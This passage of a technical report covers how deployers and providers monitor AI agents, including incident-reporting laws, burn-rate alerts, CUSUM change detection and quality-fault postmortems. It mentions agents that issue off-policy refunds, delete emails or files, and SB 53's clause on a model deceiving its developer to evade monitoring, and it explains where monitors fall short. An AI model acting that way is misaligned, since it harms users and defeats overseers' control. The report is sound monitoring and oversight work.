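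Anyone who saw both the deployer's first wrong refund and the provider's update log would see the likely cause within minutes. The deployer could then withdraw the refund tool, and the provider could roll back the update for everyone. Until one of them contacts the other, neither has the full explanation, and other deployers may be losing money in the same way.

The response identifier in the `chat` span could help both companies refer to the same model call, but only if the provider still has a record of it. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. An inline monitor, which checks a request or output before it takes effect, can still work. It may cover much of a run, because an agent often resends the conversation so far with each model call. But an after-the-fact monitor has no stored text to check, and when a new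 kind of failure is discovered, the provider can't search past traffic for earlier cases.

Privacy limits the provider even without such a contract. Rao and colleagues collect several examples from the literature. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of an agent's activities can identify its user. Some tools report only aggregate patterns in how people use a model. Those patterns could reveal a sudden rise in refund conversations, but probably not a single refund that broke a shop's policy.

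Deployers cannot always see a model's reasoning. Many models generate intermediate text before an answer, and some providers withhold this text or return only a summary. The newer conventions let a trace record how many reasoning tokens the model used, which helps the deployer track costs. If the reasoning behind a bad refund mentioned the chance of a good review, as might have happened with the agent that IBM found, the deployer might never see that reasoning.

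The other is a model change that nobody announces. The provider decides what runs under the name of the answering model, and may add a safety filter or change the serving software without changing that name. If the deployer reaches the model through an intermediary, even the recorded provider name may be wrong because, as OpenTelemetry warns, it reflects only the recording software's best knowledge. Requesting a dated version, where one exists, rules out some changes, but the deployer still depends on the provider to keep everything around that version the same.

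### What NIST heard about logs and sharing

Rao and colleagues found that these problems extend beyond any single pair of companies. They list logging across distributed infrastructure as one difficulty of operational monitoring, and cite Srikumar and others, who found that developers, hosts and providers each have "only partial information" after deployment. According to another of their sources, model developers do not know how customers use a model unless a deployer monitors that use and shares what it learns.

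Workshop attendees described the same gap from the user's side. They could not see what outside applications did with their data. Some did not know which AI systems their own staff used, because staff also used personal accounts and devices, where the employer would have no trace of their activity.

Coding assistants, for example, produce different kinds of record. *Inside the LLM Call* describes three assistants. GitHub's Copilot in the VS Code editor emits traces, metrics and events. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both export log events and metrics, and Claude Code also has traces in beta. A firm whose programmers use all three would need to combine these records before it could apply one rule to them. General-purpose agents vary too. AAIF, a foundation for open-source agent projects, notes that OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, has an official plug-in for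 exporting traces, while another agent, Hermes, relies more on transcripts.

Access can decide whether an investigation succeeds. In one exercise that Rao and colleagues cite, teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Deployers of rented models would normally lack it too. The objective was planted deliberately, so the exercise provides little evidence about how often deployers need training data to explain ordinary faults.

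Even a company that wants to share its findings may not know where to send them. One attendee asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" Rao and colleagues also cite the lack of a central body to receive reports.

### What the law requires, and when its clocks start

The main AI incident laws would not cover the refund agent. They apply to systems that can seriously affect people's lives and to the largest general-purpose models, and they place most duties on the companies that make them.

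The EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but it uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from this report. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on a rented model can therefore be the tool's provider, while the employer that uses it is the deployer. A firm that builds a tool for its own use may be both.

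Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems according to the instructions for use and to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, then the authorities and any importer or distributor. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, including data that deployers may supply, and Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents.

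Those duties do not yet apply. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 72 and 73 concern high-risk systems, so in practice they will apply from the same dates.

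The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can sign to help show compliance, adds specific deadlines. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

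| Rule | Event that starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | The model provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
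| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer learns of an incident or determines that one occurred | 72 hours |

These are outer limits under Article 73, which also requires a report immediately after the provider establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Under the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, the reporting period began when a developer learned of an incident or of facts that supported a reasonable belief in one. The governor's announcement of the amended law instead referred to "determining that an incident occurred", which would give a developer more time because an investigation can take weeks to reach a determination.

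None of these reporting periods starts when the incident begins. Suppose two developers each have a critical safety incident on 1 March that does not pose an imminent risk. One discovers it on 3 March and must report it to California by 18 March. The other has weaker monitoring, discovers it on 30 April and has until 15 May. Both meet their deadlines, and a third developer that never discovers its incident never faces one. The rules limit how long a company can wait to report a known incident, but they don't directly limit how long it can take to detect one.

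Reporting rules can discourage a company from looking for incidents. Better monitoring may find more reportable incidents, each of which brings paperwork and perhaps an investigation, while a competitor that monitors less appears to have a cleaner record. The Act's monitoring duties counteract this once they apply. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Neither law sets a deadline for noticing an incident.

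The definitions give companies some incentive to detect misbehaviour early. The Act's serious incidents and most of SB 53's critical safety incidents involve harm that has already occurred, so a company that halts a system before anyone is hurt may have nothing to report. SB 53 makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A company must report such deception even if it stops the model before anyone is hurt, but it may avoid the duty if it never looks for it. Requiring every report to estimate when the misbehaviour began, as well as state when it was discovered, would at least let regulators see how long detection took.

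## Service-level indicators for model quality

A trace shows what happened in only one run, so detecting a gradual decline in quality requires counting the bad runs. Google's reliability engineers have a standard way of turning such counts into alerts. It also works for model quality, but the alerts arrive much later than they would for an outage, and the counts are less reliable.

### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

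A service-level indicator (SLI) measures how well a service is doing. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends dividing the number of good events by the total number of events, so that 100% means nothing is broken. A service-level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator over a period, such as 99.9% over 30 days. The error budget is 100% minus the objective. In Google's example, a service with a 99.9% objective receives 3 million requests in four weeks and can fail 3,000 of them, so an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

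Google distinguishes an indicator's specification, which is the outcome that matters to users, from the way a team measures that outcome. For example, "the share of refunds that follow the policy" is a specification. A deployer could measure it with a program that applies the policy, a judge model or staff who review a sample, and the three methods would probably give different numbers.

Google's *Service Level Objectives* advises teams to start with what users care about rather than what is easy to measure. It recommends that every system track correctness, but notes that reliability engineers are usually not responsible for meeting a correctness target, because correctness often depends on the data rather than the infrastructure. At a company that runs an AI agent, this could leave no one responsible for correctness, the most important indicator.

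An error budget also gives every failure the same weight. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, most commonly when it ran without protections and mistook a user's home directory for a temporary one. If a service handles a million runs a month with a 99.9% objective, five such deletions use 0.5% of its monthly error budget. Approval steps and caps suit destructive actions like these better than an error budget.

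### Six indicators for text and actions

| Indicator | Good event | When the signal arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The run achieves what the user asked for | When the run ends, or weeks later if the outcome is disputed | The agent may have used forbidden means |
| Tool-call validity | The tool accepts the call | Within seconds | A call can be valid and wrong |
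| Groundedness | The documents given to the model support its answer | Minutes, once a judge model has compared them | The documents may be out of date |
| Correction or retry rate | The user does not correct, repeat or undo the work | Minutes to days | Users don't correct errors they haven't noticed |
| Refusal rate | The model answers a legitimate request | Seconds to minutes | Fewer refusals can mean more help or weaker safeguards |
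| Judged acceptability | A judge model or reviewer accepts the output | Minutes for a model, days for people | The judge makes mistakes |

For the customer-service agent that IBM found, completion, tool-call validity, corrections and refusals would probably have looked normal or better. Only groundedness and judged acceptability could have revealed the problem, and only if the judge had access to the refund policy.

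An agent can also complete a task in a dangerous way, which a completion rate would not show. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which edits files by submitting patches to a tool. When a patch failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again. A run that finished both steps would count as a success, but an interruption between them could leave the user without the file. Counting failed patches and deletions would reveal this risk earlier than counting finished tasks.

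Averages can hide a fault that affects few users. In one of Google's examples, 5% of requests are 20 times slower than a typical request, and the average stays flat during the day while the slowest requests change significantly. A deployer can calculate a quality indicator separately for each model version, tool or language, but each group then contains fewer outputs. Providers' public figures are often too coarse for this kind of breakdown. OpenAI's status page aggregates availability across all customer tiers, models and error types. On the same page, the first notice in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) left it unclear whether the model's answers were worse or only slower.

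### Burn-rate alerts over several windows

To learn before the 30 days are over that it is likely to miss an objective, a team can track the burn rate, which is the current failure rate divided by the error budget. At a burn rate of 1, a 30-day budget lasts 30 days, and at 2 it lasts 15. A total outage under a 99.9% objective has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses the whole budget in 43 minutes.

Simpler alerting rules can fire too often or miss serious failures. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes an alert that fires whenever the failure rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1%. It could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its 99.9% objective. If the failure rate must stay high for ten minutes before the alert fires, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers it.

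Google's preferred method builds an alert as follows:

1. Choose how much of the budget justifies interrupting someone, such as 2% in one hour.
2. Convert this to a burn rate. A 30-day period has 720 hours, and 2% of 720 is 14.4, so the service is using its budget 14.4 times too fast.
3. Multiply by the error budget to get a failure rate. With a 99.9% objective, this is 14.4 × 0.1%, or 1.44%.
4. Fire only if the failure rate exceeds this threshold over both the last hour and the last five minutes. The short window makes the alert stop soon after the problem does.
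5. Add longer windows with lower thresholds to catch slower failures.

The table gives Google's recommended starting values and the failure rates they imply for two objectives. A page interrupts an engineer immediately, while a ticket waits for the next working day. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* describes a commercial monitoring product that uses the same method.

| Long and short windows | Burn rate | Action | Threshold at 99.9% | Threshold at 98% |
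|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour and 5 minutes | 14.4 | Page | 1.44% | 28.8% |
| 6 hours and 30 minutes | 6 | Page | 0.6% | 12% |
| 24 hours and 2 hours | 3 | Ticket | 0.3% | 6% |
| 3 days and 6 hours | 1 | Ticket | 0.1% | 2% |

If a service with no failures suddenly starts to fail at a constant rate, the long window reaches its threshold after

window × burn-rate threshold × error budget ÷ failure rate.

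In a total outage under a 99.9% objective, the one-hour alert fires after about 52 seconds (60 minutes × 14.4 × 0.001).

Suppose that a model gives unacceptable answers 1% of the time, against a quality objective of 98%, and an update raises this to 4%. The failure rate has quadrupled, but the burn rate is only 2, so neither the pages nor the 24-hour ticket fires. The three-day average starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point a day, so it takes 24 hours to reach the 2% threshold that opens a ticket. At 10,000 answers a day, users have received 300 extra bad answers by then, and the ticket may wait overnight. If the update had raised the failure rate to 1.9%, no alert would have fired.

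The deployer could add an alert for a burn rate of 1.5 over six hours. It would fire after four hours in this case, but it would produce more false alarms, and how many would depend partly on how many answers the deployer grades. Tightening the objective to 99% would not help, because the model's normal failure rate would use the entire error budget and keep the three-day alert constantly close to firing.

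The standard settings suit low objectives even less. Google notes that with a 90% objective, a total outage uses only 1.4% of the error budget in an hour, so an alert set to fire at 2% in an hour never can. This applies to any 30-day objective below about 93%, which would include an 85% target for an agent that attempts difficult tasks.

Small samples can make alerts too sensitive. If a service with a 99.9% objective receives ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of its monthly error budget and pages someone. A busy AI service can have the same problem if its judge grades only ten answers an hour. Google suggests adding artificial requests or combining related services, but successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect real users.

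### Correcting the rate for judge error

These calculations assume that the indicator counts failures correctly, but a judge model flags some good outputs and passes some bad ones. Its sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes. If p is the true failure rate, then

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

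Suppose a
judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity grades 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. It flags 90 of the bad outputs and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so the dashboard shows a failure rate of about 5.9% when the true rate is 1%. Under a 98% objective, the measured burn rate is 2.9 instead of 0.5, and the three-day alert fires permanently. If the true rate then quadruples to 4%, the dashboard shows 8.4%, only about 1.4 times the earlier reading.

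Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the corrected rate is (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

When failures are rare, the correction depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the specificity is really 94% but the team uses 95%, the corrected rate is about 2.2%, which wrongly puts the service outside its objective. If the specificity is really 96%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero.

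To find the judge's error rates, people have to label outputs without relying on the judge. Estimating a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 good outputs. Measuring sensitivity takes more labelling because it requires bad outputs. At a failure rate of 1%, reviewers would have to label about 10,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 100 bad ones. Reviewing only the outputs that the judge flagged takes less work, but it doesn't reveal the bad outputs that the judge missed.

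The labels also go out of date. In the earlier example of Canadian customers who received refunds in US dollars, a judge that wasn't given the order's currency would pass every bad refund, even if its sensitivity to older kinds of failure was 90%. A team therefore needs new labels when the model, the judge or the task changes, and it can't trust the corrected rate until it has them. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

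An operator deciding whether to halt may not need to correct the observed failure rate for the judge's errors. If the judge's error rates stay constant, a rise of three percentage points in the true failure rate raises the observed rate by 2.55 points, so an alert can be triggered by a change from the usual observed rate. Someone still has to check whether the service or the judge has changed.

### How long quality faults lasted at Anthropic

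In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving software degraded answers from its Claude models, which include Sonnet, Opus and Haiku. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives dates for each bug, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) gives dates for each of three changes to the company's coding agent.

| Fault | Began | First fix or reversal | Days |
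|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Token-selection bug, Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| Same bug, Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September | 17 or 18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning history | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
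| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The quality faults in Anthropic's published postmortems lasted a median of 15 days. Outages are usually much shorter. *Is ChatGPT Down?*, an October 2026 article by IBTimes Australia, reports that a tracking service counted 45 OpenAI incidents in 90 days, with a median length of just under two hours. A December IBTimes Australia article with the same title reports that OpenAI posted a public notice seven minutes after users began to report an outage. The comparison is rough, because it involves two companies and Anthropic may have published postmortems only for its more serious quality faults.

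The routing bug at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users received many poor answers while others noticed nothing. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes an Anthropic notice that described the affected traffic as "a small percentage" of requests, which fits the early share better than the later one.

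Even a perfect quality indicator might have missed the early phase. Suppose that 1% of Sonnet 4's answers were normally unacceptable, that the objective was 98% acceptable answers, and that every misrouted request failed. The failure rate would have risen to about 1.8% and stayed there for 24 days, too low to trigger any of Google's alerts. Calculating the indicator separately for each type of server could have revealed the fault, since the bad answers came from one type.

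The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A simple program could count such characters without a judge model, and Anthropic has since added a test for them to its deployment process.

The third bug was harder to reproduce, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. A model generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. Anthropic's software made some of these calculations at different levels of numerical precision, so it sometimes dropped the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 handled one case of this. In August 2025 engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens.

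Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the change on a small group. These checks missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that grades only the final answer may miss them. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like ordinary variation in feedback until late August, when Anthropic opened an investigation. When complaints spiked on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

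Privacy controls also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly those users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not freely examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. The postmortem gives no estimate of the delay.

Anthropic began deploying the routing fix on 4 September but did not finish on its own platform until 16 September, 42 days after onset. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

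Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems. Continuous tests can still miss a rare fault. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers at random, there is a 45% chance that none of 100 test requests will be affected. If one is affected, a single bad answer is hard to distinguish from chance.

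### Later investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had a similar problem in autumn 2025, when users complained that Codex had become worse. Tibo reports that neither the team's own use of Codex nor the main product metrics immediately showed a decline. The team then trained predictive models to relate hourly user retention to factors such as software version, server cluster and hardware. These models, together with evaluations on each type of hardware, indicated that Codex performed slightly worse on some older machines, which OpenAI removed. Retention is a useful indicator because measuring it doesn't require reading conversations, but people also stop using a product for reasons unrelated to its quality.

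The team found only small faults, one of which made the model switch languages mid-answer in less than 0.25% of sessions. A fault this rare would barely change an overall quality score, but counting language switches directly could reveal it.

Anthropic's longest fault in 2026 began as a deliberate trade-off. Users had complained that Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that it appeared frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default effort level. In internal tests, the change slightly reduced intelligence and significantly reduced delay on most tasks. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days. A response-time indicator would have shown an improvement throughout that period.

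The lost-reasoning bug came from an attempt to cut computing costs. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Instead it did so on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices. The change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

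An ordinary cost indicator might have revealed it sooner. Clearing the reasoning also stopped the system from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A fall in the share of reused input after long breaks would have pointed to the affected sessions without anyone grading answers.

The instruction to write less had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the fault when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The fault lasted only four days, perhaps because the company was already investigating complaints about the earlier changes.

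Outsiders can build indicators from traces too. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first, although Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit. A deployer could track the share of edits that follow a reading of the relevant file. The measure needs no judge, but the share could also change because users start bringing different tasks.

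Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the same version as customers and to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. When a change might reduce quality, the company will also release it more gradually, but this leaves fewer outputs in which to notice a problem.

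## How many outputs it takes to notice a change or a rare failure

The number of outputs a team needs to notice a fault depends on how often the system failed before, how often it fails now and how many false alarms the team will accept. If the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a team with a good detection rule needs thousands of graded outputs to notice the change. The calculation is different for a failure that happens once in a million outputs, because the team wants to catch the first case and can't wait for a trend.

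### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a judge model or a reviewer grades outputs one at a time as good or bad, and the failure rate rises from 1% to 2% at some unknown moment. A single bad output is weak evidence of the change, since the system also produced bad outputs before it. The team wants a rule that raises an alarm soon after the change but seldom before it. Statisticians call this problem sequential, or quickest, change detection.

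The standard rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score, W, that starts at zero. After the nth output,

W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + s(n)),

and the alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold. The step s(n) is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of that output under the new failure rate, divided by its probability under the old one. Here a failure adds ln(0.02 ÷ 0.01), or 0.693, and a good output subtracts about 0.010, so one failure outweighs about 68 good outputs. Before the shift, failures come about once in 100 outputs and the score keeps falling back to zero. Afterwards they come about once in 50 and the score climbs. Because the score never goes below zero, a long good record can't offset a new fault.

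A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show this with simulated data in which a small shift occurs at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations after it occurred. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how much delay is unavoidable. No rule is fastest for every possible moment of change, as the review *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, so Lorden compared rules by their worst case. Let γ be the average number of outputs between false alarms while nothing has changed. The least achievable delay is then about

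ln(γ) ÷ KL.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, which here equals the average step of the score after the shift. For an old failure rate p₀ and a new rate p₁,

KL = p₁ ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)).

For a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, KL is about 0.0039. If the team accepts one false alarm per million judged outputs, ln(γ) is 13.8, and detection takes about 3,500 judged outputs. About 70 of those are failures, compared with 35 at the 1% rate. If the team judges only 1% of its traffic, the system produces about 350,000 outputs before the alarm.

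CUSUM with a threshold of ln(γ) matches Lorden's formula more closely as false alarms become rarer, but the formula is still rough at one false alarm per million judged outputs. The threshold at that rate, ln(1,000,000) or 13.8, is stricter than necessary because false alarms would come hundreds of millions of judged outputs apart. By a standard approximation, a threshold of about 8 would give one false alarm per million judged outputs and cut the delay to about 1,800 outputs. A team can find the right threshold for its own rates by simulation.

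The table keeps the stricter threshold and applies the same rule to a service that gives 10,000 answers a day.

| New failure rate | Judged outputs until the alarm | Delay if the team judges every answer | Delay if it judges 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | about 4,300 | 10 hours | 43 days |
| 2% | about 3,500 | 8.5 hours | 35 days |
| 4% | about 770 | 1.8 hours | 8 days |
| 10% | about 230 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |

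For the same service with every answer judged, Google's standard burn-rate alerts would have taken 24 hours to detect the rise to 4% and missed the rise to 1.9%. CUSUM is faster because the team tunes it to the service's normal failure rate rather than to an objective.

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 590 judged outputs to the 3,500. Detecting a smaller shift takes many more: about 12,600 for a rise from 1% to 1.5%, even if the team tunes the rule for exactly that rise.

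Judge errors also slow detection. If the true rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the judge in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would flag 6.7% of outputs instead of 5.9%. KL then falls to about 0.0006, and detection takes about 22,000 judged outputs, six times as many as with a perfect judge. A team could detect the shift sooner with a nearly perfect judge, even if that judge graded only a fifth as many outputs in the same time.

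### When the assumptions fail

These figures assume that the team knows both failure rates and that one output's failure doesn't make another's more likely. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes the same yes-or-no CUSUM for monitoring how often hospital patients have bad outcomes. Hospitals can often estimate the usual rate from past patients, but an AI service that changes its model every few weeks has less past data for that estimate.

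It is safer to tune CUSUM for the smallest rise that matters. If the team tunes it for a rise to 4% but the rate only doubles to 2%, the score still drifts downwards on average and reaches the threshold only by chance. A rule tuned for a rise to 2% still detects a rise to 4%, though it takes about 770 judged outputs, compared with about 530 for a rule tuned for 4%. Underestimating the normal rate causes false alarms, roughly one every 17,000 judged outputs if the rule assumes 1% and the rate is really 1.5%.

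The assumption that outputs are independent is harder to justify. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a deployed model's outputs form a dependent process, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts. Twenty failures in a row are enough to trigger an alarm when the threshold is 13.8, and one user who keeps rephrasing the same impossible question could produce them. Counting each conversation once would prevent this, as would judging a small random sample of outputs, which would rarely include two from the same conversation.

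Xie also notes that drift can start in the prompts, the documents a system retrieves, its tools or its refusal policy. So the team can't tell from a CUSUM alarm whether the model got worse or its users began to ask harder questions.

Real detectors can be far slower than the theoretical limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies Lorden's formula within single answers, where the change is the first token of a false passage. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the false passages, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to scores that use less than a quarter of the information in the available signals. These results come from one preprint on one dataset. The false-alarm rate is also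 too high for an automatic halt, because the answers average about 120 tokens and even one with no false passage would typically trigger an alarm.

Ordinary statistical tests fail when someone checks them continuously. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that a 95% confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. If a team recalculates the interval after every output and acts the first time it excludes the normal rate, the team will eventually act even if the rate hasn't changed.

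"Anytime-valid" tests allow a team to check the results as often as it likes. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built one from a betting game. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and, before each batch of prompts, bets on how the scores of the old and current models will differ. If the two models behave alike, the odds are fair and no strategy can make money on average. The chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. If it does reach $20, the team concludes that the behaviour has changed.

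Richter and colleagues tried this on three small open models whose safety training they had removed by further training. They made ten altered versions of each and scored the answers for toxicity. For Llama 3, the test detected the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers, and larger changes took fewer answers to detect. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms in under 5% of trials. A team can also set the test to ignore differences below a chosen size. The test needs answers from the old model for comparison, which a deployer may not have unless it saved them.

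Methods that don't assume known failure rates usually need more data. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a confidence interval meant to hold at every sample size. Its formula would require about 32,000 judged outputs to show that a 2% failure rate exceeds 1%, partly because it doesn't make use of the fact that failures are rare. The interval also assumes a constant failure rate, so good outputs from before a change would delay detection further. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents a method for detecting changes that doesn't require known distributions and still gives an upper limit on the average detection delay.

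### Failures too rare to form a rate

An operator whose agent deletes a customer's database once in a million runs wants to catch the first deletion. Suppose a service produces 10 million outputs a day and one in a million is a failure of this kind. The team judges a random 1%, and the judge flags 80% of the failures it reads. The service then produces ten failures a day, of which the judge reads 0.1 and flags 0.08. The average wait for the first catch is

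1 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 × 0.8) = 12.5 days.

By then, 125 failures have happened. Judging every output cuts the average wait to three hours. These waits vary widely. At 1% sampling, the first catch comes within nine days half the time but takes more than 37 days one time in 20.

Reviewers also have to check the flags. If the judge wrongly flags one good output in 1,000, sampling 1% of outputs produces 100 false alarms a day. Judging every output produces 10,000, mixed in with eight real failures. Reviewers who read those flags in random order would read more than 1,000, on average, before reaching the first real failure.

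Choosing which runs to judge can help more than judging a larger number of them. If only runs that delete data can fail this way, and they make up 1% of traffic, judging all of them takes no more judge calls than the random sample and cuts the average wait from 12.5 days to three hours. This works only if the team knows in advance where the failure can occur.

If a team checks n randomly chosen outputs and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound, known as the rule of three, is the failure rate p at which the team would have only a 5% chance of finding no failures. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n.

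For the service above, a day without flags at 1% sampling covers 100,000 outputs, which would rule out failure rates above 30 per million if the judge caught every failure. The judge misses a fifth of them, so the limit is 37.5 per million, or 375 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one per million, the team needs 3.75 million outputs without a flag, which takes 37.5 days at 1% sampling or nine hours if the judge checks every output. A staged (canary) release can show much less. If it produces 1,000 outputs without a flag, that rules out only failure rates above 0.3%.

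The rule assumes that the failure rate stayed the same. A model update restarts the count, since a clean month with the old version provides little evidence about the new one. The result also depends on how often the judge catches the failure when it occurs.

### How outsiders detect a changed model

A customer who rents a model can test whether the model behind the interface has changed, which is simpler than testing for failure. If the customer sends the same prompts every time, the results can't shift just because users ask harder questions. In the earlier example of Canadian refunds paid in US dollars, the deployer's engineers spent a day searching their own code. An alarm from such a test could have pointed them to the provider.

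Early efforts used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared versions of ChatGPT on several of them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that this approach takes thousands of queries, and that the versions compared were publicly known to be different. They also describe DailyBench, which ran benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

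Benchmarks can miss changes as well. To save money, providers sometimes quantise a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantised models scored close to the originals on four benchmarks.

Comparing answers reveals more than comparing scores. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects answers from the interface and from a trusted copy of the model, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source, the models probably differ. With about 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test's median detection rate across several kinds of quantisation and watermarking was 77.4%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The detection rate was much lower for the mildest quantisation. In summer 2024, the test found that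 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (each one model served by one provider) for Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

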